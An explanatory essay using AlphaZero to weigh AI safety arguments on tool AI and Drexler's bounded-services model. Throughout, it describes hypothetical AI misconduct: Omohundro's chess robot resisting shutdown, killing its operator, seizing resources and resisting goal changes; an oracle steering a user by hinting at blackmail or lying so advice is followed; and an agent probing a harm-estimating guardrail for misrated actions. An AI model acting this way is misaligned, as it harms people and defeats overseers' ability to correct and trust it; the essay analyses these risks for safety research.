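# Superhuman game programs as evidence in the debates over tool AI and comprehensive AI services

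## How AlphaZero plans, and why a chess machine was once the example of danger

AlphaZero is a computer program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced it in December 2017 and published the full results a year later. It learned all three games by playing against itself and plays them better than any human, but it cannot do anything else.

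Because of that odd profile, people often cite AlphaZero in arguments about AI safety. Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, takes such systems as a sign that people could get superhuman ability from bounded services, which are tasks that a system performs for a client using limited resources and time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, and other critics reply that a game leaves out the open world in which planning becomes dangerous. Both sides rely on facts about how the program works. Before AlphaZero existed, the chess machine had for years been a standard example of an AI that would hurt people.

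### How the program picks a move

DeepMind's researchers gave AlphaZero the rules of each game and very little else. It had no library of human games, opening book or table of piece values. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the program uses its perfect knowledge of the rules during its search to work out which position follows from a sequence of moves, to detect the end of a game and to score the result. So AlphaZero starts with a flawless simulator of chess, which the phrase "taught itself from scratch" leaves out.

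AlphaZero's neural network takes as input the current position, the seven positions before it, and a few facts that the pieces alone don't show, such as whether castling is still legal. It outputs a probability for every move, written p, as a guess at which moves deserve attention. It also outputs a single number, v, which estimates how the game will end on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

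For chess, AlphaZero's list of moves has 4,672 entries, one for each combination of 64 starting squares and 73 ways of moving a piece. Most of these are illegal in any given position, so the program sets the illegal moves' probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. The list is AlphaZero's action space, the set of outputs it can produce, and it contains only chess moves.

AlphaZero looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations by running many simulated lines of play. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and picks a move for each side in turn until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program adds the estimate to the running average of every move that led there.

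At each step down the search tree, the program picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the running average just described. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.5 and another 0.1. After ten visits to the first move, its P/(1 + N) has fallen to 0.5/11, or about 0.045, while the untried second move's is still 0.1. Unless the first move's Q is high enough to make up the difference, the search tries the second move next. The search therefore concentrates on promising moves but keeps checking the alternatives. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

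*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the full account in the journal *Science*, traces one real decision of this kind. AlphaZero was playing white against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, which had just moved its queen to f8 on move 29. The researchers recorded the state of AlphaZero's search after 100 simulations and at each tenfold step up to a million, which takes about 17 seconds at the program's usual speed. For each stage, they list the ten most visited positions and the estimated value of each for white. The search explored pushing a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero eventually pushed a pawn to d5 instead.

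In that match the matter ended there, because training was already over. In a training game the same decision would have had a second use. Training games run on a budget of 800 simulations per move, and the program picks moves in proportion to their visit counts, so that it doesn't play the favourite every time and sees more of the game. At the end the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity:

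l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² measures how wrong the forecast was. If the network's estimate was 0.3 and that side won, the error is (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49. The symbol π stands for the share of visits each move received in the search, and the term containing it shrinks as the network's probabilities approach those shares. The last term keeps the weights small.

The π term trains the network to match the search. The search uses the network but also looks ahead, so it generally picks better moves than the network does alone. Matching the search therefore improves the network, which in turn improves the next search. The process starts from random weights and random play, and nobody has to supply examples of good moves.

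AI safety researchers call a system a planner if it chooses actions by predicting and comparing their consequences. AlphaZero is a very clear example.

### How good it got

The matches in *Science* gave each program three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Silver and colleagues report these results for the fully trained versions:

| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
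| Chess | about 9 hours | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws |
| Shogi | about 12 hours | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | about 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program | won 61% of games |

The nine-hour training time understates how much chess AlphaZero played, because 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips were generating games throughout. Still, it overtook Stockfish after only four hours. It also examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won the match when the researchers cut its thinking time to a tenth of Stockfish's. AlphaZero also won further matches against a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book.

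None of these opponents was human, but a program that could beat Stockfish in 2018 was far better at chess than any person. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the human world champion in 1997, and chess programs had kept improving in the two decades since.

AlphaZero's algorithm and network design are general. The researchers used them for all three games but trained a separate copy for each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Silver, Hubert and colleagues acknowledged the wider problem in DeepMind's own announcement, *AlphaZero* (2018), writing that AI systems could master specific skills to a very high standard but often failed when the task changed slightly.

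### The chess robot that resists the off switch

Ten years before the *Science* paper, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used a chess-playing robot as an example of a dangerous machine. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still cause harm. The paper opens with the robot. Omohundro warned that, without special precautions, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources.

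The reasoning is easiest to follow in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the talk that presented the paper. Omohundro begins by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. The argument is the same whether engineers build the system from neural networks or theorem provers.

Omohundro then borrows a result from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel and ending up no better off by their own standards. To be safe from such losses, an agent has to behave as if it maximised expected utility, the average of some score over the outcomes it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. Omohundro expects that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself will correct its irrationalities and end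 up close to this ideal.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the robot a utility function that rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. If the robot would win W more games if left running, and there is a probability q that someone unplugs it first, its expected score is (1 − q)W. Lowering q raises that score, so cutting q from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 0.4W expected wins. If the roboticist is likely to keep trying to unplug the robot, its best move may be to kill the roboticist, since nothing in the utility function penalizes murder.

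Omohundro reaches his other conclusions by the same reasoning. More computing power means better chess, and money buys chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. If someone tried to change its goal to include checkers, it would resist, because the altered robot would play less chess. Omohundro does not think forbidding the robot to modify itself would fix this, because a capable system would try to get around the ban, perhaps by building a second machine to do the forbidden work.

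This argument can sound like a caricature, and Cision's press release *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, which publicised a later version, added to that impression. The actual claim is more qualified. Omohundro limited it to "sufficiently powerful" systems, and used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro also wanted people to keep building autonomous machines, but with better goals. Chess was the example because it is simple and seems harmless, as Omohundro (2016) explained in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, and the same logic would apply to almost any simple goal. In the post's one-sentence version of the self-protection argument, a system whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play any chess when it is off. Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew reportedly understood this easily, but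 adult audiences had trouble with it, and some people stood up and shouted.

The example may be older than Omohundro's paper. Drexler recalls a conversation around 1990 in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, observed that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could be served by a subgoal as broad as converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. This is one person's memory of a conversation nearly thirty years earlier, so it is weak evidence for Minsky's exact words, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Minsky's version is starker in one respect, because his machine only has to play one game extremely well, while Omohundro's robot tries to win as many games as it can.

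### From a chess robot to a general thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these examples into two general claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. One of these claims, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, meaning the goal that it pursues for its own sake. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever. The thesis is about what is possible, and doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a very intelligent machine the goal they had in mind.

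Orthogonality alone isn't enough to predict how an agent will behave, since a brilliant agent whose goal is to count sand might be peaceful. The prediction comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same subgoals, because these make success more likely. The subgoals include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. Omohundro's drives are the same idea, and Bostrom credits him for it, but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, nobody would say that most people have a drive to file their tax return, though they have a good instrumental reason to do it.

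In his argument for self-preservation, Bostrom assumes that the agent's final goal extends some way into the future. An agent whose goal will still be unfinished tomorrow has a reason to be around tomorrow. The argument as Bostrom states it doesn't apply to an agent without such a goal.

"Agent" here means a system best described as pursuing goals by planning and acting in an environment. Omohundro's robot is clearly one. An oracle only answers questions, and a planning oracle answers them with plans. AlphaZero can be either, depending on how people connect it. When it plays a match, it is an agent whose environment is the game. If a grandmaster types in a position and reads the recommended move off a screen, the same search serves as a planning oracle.

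### The machine that only played chess

In December 2018, a few weeks after the *Science* paper, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, attacked Omohundro's chess example. It objected that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of chess moves that its designers defined. The post somewhat overstates its target by having Omohundro warn people about simple chess algorithms, when his argument was about far more capable systems. But it was reacting to real experience, since people had by then lived with superhuman chess programs for about twenty years.

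AlphaZero fits Omohundro's description in several ways. Its training rewards good results in chess and gives no weight to human welfare. It cannot win games while switched off. More computing makes it stronger. In shogi, it won 46% of its games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time, and 91.2% with equal time. Omohundro argued from these same facts that a chess robot would have reasons to resist being unplugged and to seek more hardware. Yet neither AlphaZero nor Stockfish has ever resisted a shutdown, copied itself onto another machine or tried to acquire more chips.

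## Tool AI and whether a program that only displays its plans is safe

Omohundro's chess robot causes trouble because it can act. An obvious remedy is tool AI, a program that works out the best options, shows them to people and leaves any action to them. Chess players already use their engines this way. It is less clear whether this would keep people safe if the program were planning something much larger than a chess game.

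### Google Maps as the model

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, worked out the idea while assessing the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) records a phone call and six weeks of emails between him and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who thought the institute's work was important. Karnofsky started from the premise that if a computer can calculate what the world will look like after each possible action, its programmers can have it report the answer instead of acting on it.

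Karnofsky's model for tool AI was Google Maps. The driver enters a destination, and the program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like it can change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky sketched code for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle roughly any intellectual task, that would work the same way. The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule. It then goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, and keeps the action with the highest score. Finally, it reports that action to the user, with its predictions broken down so that a person can follow them.

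Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, distinguishes a tool from an agent by what each does with the result of a calculation. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data D. The agent is then instructed to carry out A, while the tool is instructed to summarise the calculation, including what A would lead to and which other actions scored well. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from what comes after it, so they could leave out the instruction to act. He gave the chess engine Rybka as one example of existing software that works this way.

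On this view, a tool has no goals of its own. Google Maps has no incentive to trick a driver, since nothing in the program scores higher when the driver follows its directions. If a tool would benefit from more data, it would tell the user what to collect and why instead of collecting it itself. Karnofsky distinguished tools from the oracles he had seen other writers discuss, which he understood to be AIs with their own goals, confined in a box.

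He told Tallinn that such a system would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about somebody using it to take over the world than about the program running out of control.

Tallinn's main objection was that the missing line is very easy to put back, because someone could write a short "master" program that asks the oracle what to do, does it, and asks again. His example was one that keeps asking which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. When Tallinn asked whether adding such a loop would be trivial, Karnofsky answered "probably though not definitely", and said he expected people to leave it out until they were confident it was safe. Tallinn put the chance that the first AGI would be a tool, have no side effects and never be used to build another kind of AGI at under 10%, mostly because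 so many things had to go right together.

Karnofsky also discussed chess, six years before AlphaZero. He accepted that a program given only the rules could in theory become a superhuman player by trial and error. He doubted that this approach would work for general intelligence, because it seemed to need a perfect simulation of the entire real world. He also noted that the superhuman chess programs of the time owed much more to humans writing good algorithms than to self-teaching. AlphaZero has since made that last observation out of date, but it learned inside a perfect simulator of its game, so it isn't a counterexample to his doubt about the real world.

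### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, doesn't claim that a planning oracle is impossible, or even that it's the wrong thing to build. The claim is that building a safe one takes most of the same work as building a safe agent. The technical part of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A planner for real problems can't check every possible action, so its answer depends on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for.
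2. If it plans much better than people do, people often won't be able to check the answer.
3. Getting it to explain itself means having it model the user and choose what to tell them, and a badly chosen rule for doing that can hurt the user.
4. So somebody has to solve hard problems about goals and human values even if the program never acts.

To illustrate the first premise, Yudkowsky starts with how one would program Google Maps. An obvious choice is A* search, a textbook method. For each partial route, A* adds the distance so far, g, to an optimistic estimate of the distance remaining, h, and extends the partial route with the lowest total. As long as h never overestimates, the first complete route it selects is the shortest. If that's too slow, a programmer can use weighted A*, which multiplies h by a number above 1 so that the search more strongly favors places that look close to the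 destination.

The shortcut can change the answer. Suppose a driver can go through town A, which takes 10 minutes to reach and is 10 minutes from the destination, or through town B, which takes 16 minutes to reach and is 6 minutes from the destination. The program estimates the remaining time as 10 minutes from A and 5 from B. Ordinary A* compares 10 + 10 = 20 with 16 + 5 = 21, explores A first and finds the 20-minute route. With a weight of 2 on the estimates, it compares 10 + 20 = 30 with 16 + 10 = 26, explores B first and returns the 22-minute route. The program had the right goal and could calculate the exact time of any complete route, but its search method still produced a route two minutes slower than the best one.

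A driver hardly cares if a suggested route takes two minutes longer than the best one. Yudkowsky worries about a system that searches for a plan to cure a disease or design a machine, where it will never get near the true optimum. He expects it to output whichever good-looking plan its algorithm can easily generate, and nobody would be able to tell from the request what that plan will be like.

Yudkowsky's second example is the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. People could check any proposed solution exactly throughout, but they had no good way to tell how far a scrambled cube was from a solved one. Yudkowsky concludes that to beat humanity's solutions to the cube, a planning oracle must be able to do original computer science research and write its own code.

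Yudkowsky's claim is too strong as a general rule about superhuman planners. AlphaZero plays superhuman Go without writing any code, because its designers supplied the search method. But Yudkowsky was answering Karnofsky's more specific suggestion that an AGI might come from copying the way humans make predictions and running it on better hardware. Humans got to 20 moves by studying the structure of the problem and building a new program to exploit it, not by using their native planning ability faster. A general planner that could do the same would be formidable even if it never changed its own code.

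Yudkowsky uses Deep Blue to address the second premise. Suppose the program recommends a pawn move as the only way to avoid losing. The full explanation would be a tree of billions of move sequences, ending in positions rated by a formula. An oracle might likewise recommend a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, and nobody could verify that the protein would fold as predicted.

Asking for plans that people can understand may not fix this. Yudkowsky borrows a reader's example in which a patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that the patient will certainly die soon, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The prediction was accurate, and the patient understood it. A program designed only to reach a good outcome might instead give the patient false information to bring that outcome about. Yudkowsky's point is that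 "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that somebody would have to turn into mathematics. He doesn't say that any of these failures is certain.

### How many tools does the reply cover?

Some readers thought Yudkowsky's argument applied to only a small subset of tools. They pointed out that Google Maps neither does computer science research nor manipulates drivers. Even if a tool that could out-think humanity at everything would be dangerous, they argued, there might be a huge range of useful tools below that level. Theorem provers had already found results that humans hadn't, without doing human-like research. One commenter compared a chess program, which runs a simple fixed search over a fixed representation of the board, with a system that generates new ideas and writes programs to test them. The commenter judged the idea-generating system both more effective and riskier.

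This objection works against a blanket claim that tools are unsafe, but Yudkowsky hadn't made one. Karnofsky wanted a system far more general than Google Maps, one that could cure diseases and design superweapons on request. Tallinn had suggested to him in 2011 that such a tool was either a narrow AI, safe because it fell well below human level in something crucial such as programming or predicting people, or really an oracle, which seemed safe because everyone was picturing it working on a narrow problem. Rybka and AlphaZero are narrow AIs, so their good record supports the safety of narrow tools much more than the safety of Karnofsky's general one.

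Karnofsky tried to make the general case more precise in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply. He took AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and proposed a program that would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. The program would have no procedure for carrying out the policy. People would read the output and keep adjusting the scoring rule until the policy looked safe.

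Yudkowsky answered that AIXI has nothing readable to print. It predicts its own future inputs by combining a huge range of programs, and nobody knows which parts of those programs, if any, stand for people or houses. Asking an AI about a plan's "effects" can also fail. Suppose one of two ways to rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house would destroy her music collection. If the AI's model of human values leaves out music, its report may omit this loss, and if the AI lists every physical consequence, the report will be too long for anyone to finish.

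Karnofsky replied that ordinary software routinely overcomes such problems. He couldn't make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but he could read the route map. Chess engines also support his point, since an engine can show its predicted line of play and a score, and a player can follow both on a board. That works partly because the player and the engine both have a complete description of the position. In the burning-house example, the user and the program don't share a complete description of the situation, and the interface has to select which details to show.

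### A plan to beat a grandmaster

To test the distinction between displaying and acting, suppose a beginner asks an oracle for a plan to beat a grandmaster at chess.

A complete plan has to say what to do after every possible reply. If the grandmaster has 30 legal moves each turn, then after ten replies there are 30¹⁰ lines, or about 590 trillion. If the oracle instead plans only for the reply it expects each turn, and is right 98% of the time, a 40-move plan has only about a 45% chance of lasting to the end. A grandmaster who suspects such a plan can also break it with one unexpected move. General advice such as "capture towards the centre" is short, but a beginner who follows it will still lose to the grandmaster.

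So the useful answer is "play this, then ask me again". The beginner plays the move, reports the reply, gets another move, and so on until the game is over. The oracle only displays suggestions and the beginner only relays messages, but together they are an agent that plays chess. This is Tallinn's master program with a person in place of the code.

The beginner can still refuse a move, which is the safeguard that tool AI is supposed to provide. That safeguard is of little use here, because a beginner who vetoes every move that looks strange will lose much of the program's strength, and one who vetoes nothing adds no safety.

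Turning a tool into part of an agent is not dangerous in itself. With a program like AlphaZero, the loop takes in chess positions and gives out chess moves, so the worst it can do to the beginner is lose the game.

The situation is different if the oracle also knows about the world outside the board and searches for whatever plan is most likely to win. It might then tell the beginner to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid and come back for more instructions. The grandmaster concludes that the beginner knows about an affair, and loses on purpose. The beginner is still only relaying messages, and may not know what the question means.

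*Tools want to become agents* (2014) generalises the "ask me again" answer. A tool that looks for the best plan will consider all the resources its controller has, including the tool itself, which may be smarter than anything else available. So the best plan may well put the AI in charge of carrying it out. Despite the paper's title, the argument applies even if the tool wants nothing, provided that its search is good and that intelligence helps in carrying out the plan.

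### Advice with no reason to persuade

The Madrid plan influences the opponent. An oracle might also influence its own client by shading the truth so that the client follows its recommendations. Drexler's answer to this in *Reframing Superintelligence* depends on what developers train the oracle to achieve.

Say a chess adviser is choosing which of two moves to recommend. A queen sacrifice wins 80% of the time if the client plays it, but it looks frightening, and the client will accept it only half the time. A quiet move wins 60% of the time, and the client will accept it 95% of the time. If the client rejects the advice, they play their own move and win 20% of the time.

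If the developers score the adviser on actual wins, the sacrifice is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the quiet move is worth 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.58. But if the adviser lies about how safe the sacrifice is, and the lie raises acceptance to 90%, the sacrifice is worth 0.74, so training on this score can reward the adviser for manipulating its client.

Drexler proposes scoring the advice on what happens if the client follows it. The sacrifice then scores 0.8 and the quiet move 0.6, however likely the client is to accept either, so the adviser gains nothing by lying. Drexler also suggests that advisers offer several options with their benefits, drawbacks and risks, since people's preferences rarely reduce to one number.

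This answers one specific worry well, and Drexler doesn't claim that it does more. It doesn't protect against a plan that meets the request in some horrible way. For that, Drexler relies on the quality of the options and of their assessment. Developers also need to be careful about what "if the client follows it" means. If they estimate the value of the sacrifice from past games in which clients played it, those clients may be mostly strong players who knew how to follow it up, which would make the estimate too high for a beginner.

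Because the advice in the grandmaster game is repeated, the value of the first move depends on whether the client follows the advice on the second. An adviser that conditions only on the current move can therefore still gain by winning the client's trust for later moves. The developers could avoid this by scoring each move as though the client will follow all later advice. AlphaZero's search already comes close to this, because it evaluates a move by looking at good continuations for both sides and has no representation of a client who might not follow the advice.

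Drexler worries more about competition between developers. If they compete for users, the adviser people like best may attract more users than the one that gives the best advice, just as false news stories can get more attention than true ones. Unless something counteracts this, he expects competition to favour systems that strongly manipulate people's choices.

### Whether tools can compete

The best-known case against relying on tools is also based on competition. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will beat tools for two reasons, and that even people who agree tools are safer will therefore be under pressure to give them up.

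One reason is economic. A person has to read a tool's output and act on it, and people are slow and expensive, so a company that lets its AI act will outcompete one that doesn't. Yudkowsky had made a related point against Karnofsky's belief that most software just makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without asking for approval, and trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to approve them.

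Drexler accepts this for fast decisions such as missile defence and trading, but not for strategy, where choices take longer and mistakes do more harm. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a general or a chief executive can choose among them without losing much time. His argument seems right when a few large choices matter most, but it's less convincing when the work consists of thousands of small steps, each depending on the last, as in the chess game.

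Gwern also argues that agents would be more intelligent than tools, as well as quicker to use. A system that is good at choosing actions can also choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a hard problem. A system that can't make these choices would learn less from the same resources.

AlphaZero fits this second argument quite well, since its own choices determined which positions it learned from and where its search spent computing time. Nobody could have trained it by having a person approve each move. Even when a grandmaster uses it purely as a tool, its skill comes from having learned by acting. But it acted only inside a simulated game, so it is evidence that making choices helps a system learn, not that those choices have to affect the outside world.

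Large language models are partly evidence for the opposite view. They got most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text that they had no part in choosing. Developers then turned them into agents much as Tallinn described, with a program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next action and carries it out. So a tool can apparently learn a lot without acting, but people soon turn it into an agent.

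Gwern also lists ways an oracle could go wrong even without competition. It might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world to make it more predictable. Even a perfectly safe oracle can serve a malicious user, the danger Karnofsky himself had raised.

### Tool AI as something to enforce

Karnofsky became much more worried about AI after this exchange. In 2016 he listed the importance of AI risk among the major issues he had changed his mind about, and Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then led, made AI risk a priority.

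Most people who favour tools today don't share his 2012 expectation that AI would develop as tools by default. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Aguirre wants governments to stop companies from building systems that have all three, partly by capping the computing power they can use, and to encourage powerful tools instead. His proposal would allow AlphaZero, because it has high intelligence of one kind but almost no generality. Gwern's economic argument doesn't refute a proposal like this, but if agents do outcompete tools, that suggests the rules would need strong enforcement.

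RAND, the American policy research organisation, has modelled the economics of a similar choice. Its "Tool World" restricts AI to assisting people, while its "Agent World" allows systems that can replicate themselves and do tasks on their own at least as well as humans. RAND treats these as extremes, with many mixed arrangements possible between them.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One builds theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities instead of a single confident answer. Developers would train it to understand the world and not to pursue goals in it. This is a much more deliberate attempt to remove goals than Karnofsky's plan to leave out the program's last line, and nearly the reverse of AlphaZero's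 training, which rewards winning.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems, among other uses. An agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system blocks it if the estimate is too high. Like the oracle in the grandmaster game, the non-agent is part of an acting loop from the start, but here it is used to block actions. Its estimates would have to be reliable even against an agent that may be searching for actions the guardrail wrongly rates as safe.

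## Drexler's argument that superhuman skill can be delivered as bounded services

The Scientist AI is an attempt to build a capable system with no goals at all. Drexler accepts systems that have goals, and even agents, provided that their tasks are bounded, which means that success depends only on results of limited scope and duration. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, he said he would call a system an agent if it is best thought of as pursuing goals, does some planning and interacts with the world. By that definition, many of the services people want are agents, including self-driving cars.

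Drexler calls his overall model comprehensive AI services (CAIS). In it, general capability comes from many services, including the service of developing new ones, so no single agent has to do everything. Whether a collection of services could do everything is a separate question from whether one service could be superhuman at a hard task without becoming dangerous. Drexler thinks one service could, and readers may assume that his evidence is programs like AlphaZero.

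### What Drexler said about games

Drexler mentioned AlphaZero in the talk when an audience member asked for concrete examples of how current technology could lead to superintelligent services. He answered that there were already piecemeal examples of superintelligence, and called AlphaZero "superintelligent in the narrow domain of Go". He also cited programs that beat people at Atari games, speech recognition, and systems that design neural networks better than human experts do. He spent the most time on the last, because AI that helps to build AI could speed up everything else. He used AlphaZero as one piece of evidence that superhuman skill was arriving one task at a time, not as evidence that superhuman systems are safe.

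Games get even less weight in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler lists beating Go masters among the things AI services already do, along with translating languages and recognising faces. He also uses Go as an example of conventional search guided by a neural network, and of a task whose best network design probably differs from that for recognising faces. He cites the 2016 paper on AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, but neither of the AlphaZero papers. To estimate the computing power needed to match a human brain, he compares image recognition, speech recognition and translation, but not games.

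Drexler's main example of a safe superhuman service is translation. A translation program takes in text in one language, puts out text in another, and then stops. But translating well takes a lot of knowledge. Translating a chemistry textbook requires some chemistry, and translating a novel requires an understanding of why people do things. Drexler imagines a translator that has complete knowledge of the world and of human beings but uses it only to turn one string of characters into another, and he doesn't think such a translator would be an agent.

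Go and translation support different parts of his case. AlphaZero is far better than any human, but Go requires no knowledge of the world, so its success can't show that a system with such knowledge would stay on task. Translation requires a great deal of knowledge, but the translators of 2018 weren't superhuman. Drexler himself cites Google's system as approaching the quality of average human translators. His claim is about systems that are both superhuman and knowledgeable, and neither example was both. So he needed an argument, and he makes one over several chapters:

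1. Learning a skill and using it are separable, so developers can release a system that no longer changes.
2. Any level of intelligence can serve a bounded task.
3. Subgoals such as self-preservation and gaining resources pay off only for goals of indefinite scope and duration.
4. If developers optimise a system for a task and charge it for the resources it uses, it will lose abilities that don't help with the task.

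If all four are true, people could get superhuman help with a task from a system that has no reason to resist shutdown and probably could not plan how to do so.

### Releasing a system that has stopped learning

People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for being able to solve hard problems. Drexler thinks the usual definitions of superintelligence blur these two meanings. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming new long-term memories, the scientist would stop learning but would still be brilliant. Someone who confuses the two meanings is likely to assume that a very capable AI must be constantly changing, so nobody can know what it will do next.

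AI developers ordinarily separate training from use. During training, the result of each game helps to adjust AlphaZero's weights. In the match against Stockfish the weights stayed fixed, so AlphaZero learned nothing from the six games it lost and received no reward for the 155 it won. Drexler argues more generally that the rewards in reinforcement learning (training by reward) are teaching signals, and that it is a mistake to picture the trained system as wanting to collect them. His example is training one system on several Atari games. The games' scores aren't comparable, so researchers keep rescaling the rewards to whatever teaches best.

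Translation works the same way. Google trained its system on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and could then release a fixed version.

For some jobs, though, a fixed system may not be good enough. The blogger Scott Alexander raised this problem in *Book Review*, his 2019 Slate Star Codex review of Drexler's work. Nobody has a large set of examples of defending a country against a nuclear attack, so a system that planned such a defence would have to rely on something like common sense, and perhaps learn as it went. By Alexander's account, Drexler agrees that this may take new kinds of AI with broad models of the world, but thinks the result could still be a service.

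Drexler has a better answer for jobs that many copies of a system do at once. If one of a company's 100,000 self-driving cars makes a new kind of mistake, engineers can fix it and update the whole fleet before it happens again. Each car then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the one to make a given mistake, while a car that learned only from its own driving would have to make every mistake itself. So fixed releases with central learning produce better drivers, and the company can also test each version before releasing it.

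This seems right about cars, but it doesn't help with the nuclear attack, because there is no fleet to learn from. A fixed system can also be harmful. AlphaZero can plan a long attack on the enemy king using frozen weights and search, and a more general frozen system could contain a bad goal picked up in training. Freezing guarantees only that the version people use is the one they tested. A commenter under the Slate Star Codex review was most worried about systems that lack even this guarantee because they keep training on the results of their own output. The commenter thought such a system would be much more clearly an agent once its model of the world included itself, and expected financial trading programs to reach that point first.

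### Clever systems with small jobs

Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that intelligence alone doesn't give a system ambitious goals. If a system can have almost any final goal however intelligent it is, then even an extremely intelligent one can have the goal of translating one sentence. People usually cite the thesis as a reason to worry, since it also implies that a brilliant machine could have a horrible goal.

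The logic is sound, and AlphaZero illustrates it well, because it plans better than any human just to win a game that will be over in a few hours. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so developers can't use it to predict which goal a system will have after training. They can choose a bounded task, score the system on it, and still end up with a system that pursues something else that happened to score well. Drexler's argument requires the system's goals to be bounded, but developers directly control only the task.

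This gap hardly matters in a machine translator like those of 2018. The network puts a sentence through a fixed series of calculations and outputs the result, with no sign of any aim beyond that. AlphaZero comes closer to having an aim, since its search favours moves with a high estimated value, but that value only estimates how the current game will end. The gap could be much wider in a system trained to handle all kinds of situations.

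In Alexander's example, developers want an adviser that can reason about a complicated world, so they train it in simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo trained by playing against itself. This sounds a little like human evolution, and it might produce agent-like drives as evolution did. If agents are easier to "evolve" than services, they might arrive first. The designers might not see a problem with that, or might not realise what they had made.

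Drexler accepts that learning in human-like environments may be essential for general intelligence. He also describes how researchers were already building agents with "curiosity", which leads them to seek out new experiences, and "imagination", which lets them plan using a learned model of the world. But he thinks people expect human-like goals to follow from human-like skills only because the two go together in humans. Humans evolved as separate organisms that competed and had to stay alive. A system that practises a huge range of bounded tasks has no such history, and he sees no reason why the practice alone would give it life goals.

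That is plausible for some training methods and not for others, and a lot depends on what the simulation rewards. If the simulated world makes agents compete to survive, it has the feature that Drexler blames for human ambition.

As a fallback, Drexler argues that even if training did produce an opaque and dangerous agent, developers could use its abilities to build a smaller system that kept its skill at learning but left out its troublesome goals and information. Extracting a skill from a trained system can be easier than teaching it from scratch. However, the developers would first have to notice that the agent was dangerous, and then know what to leave out.

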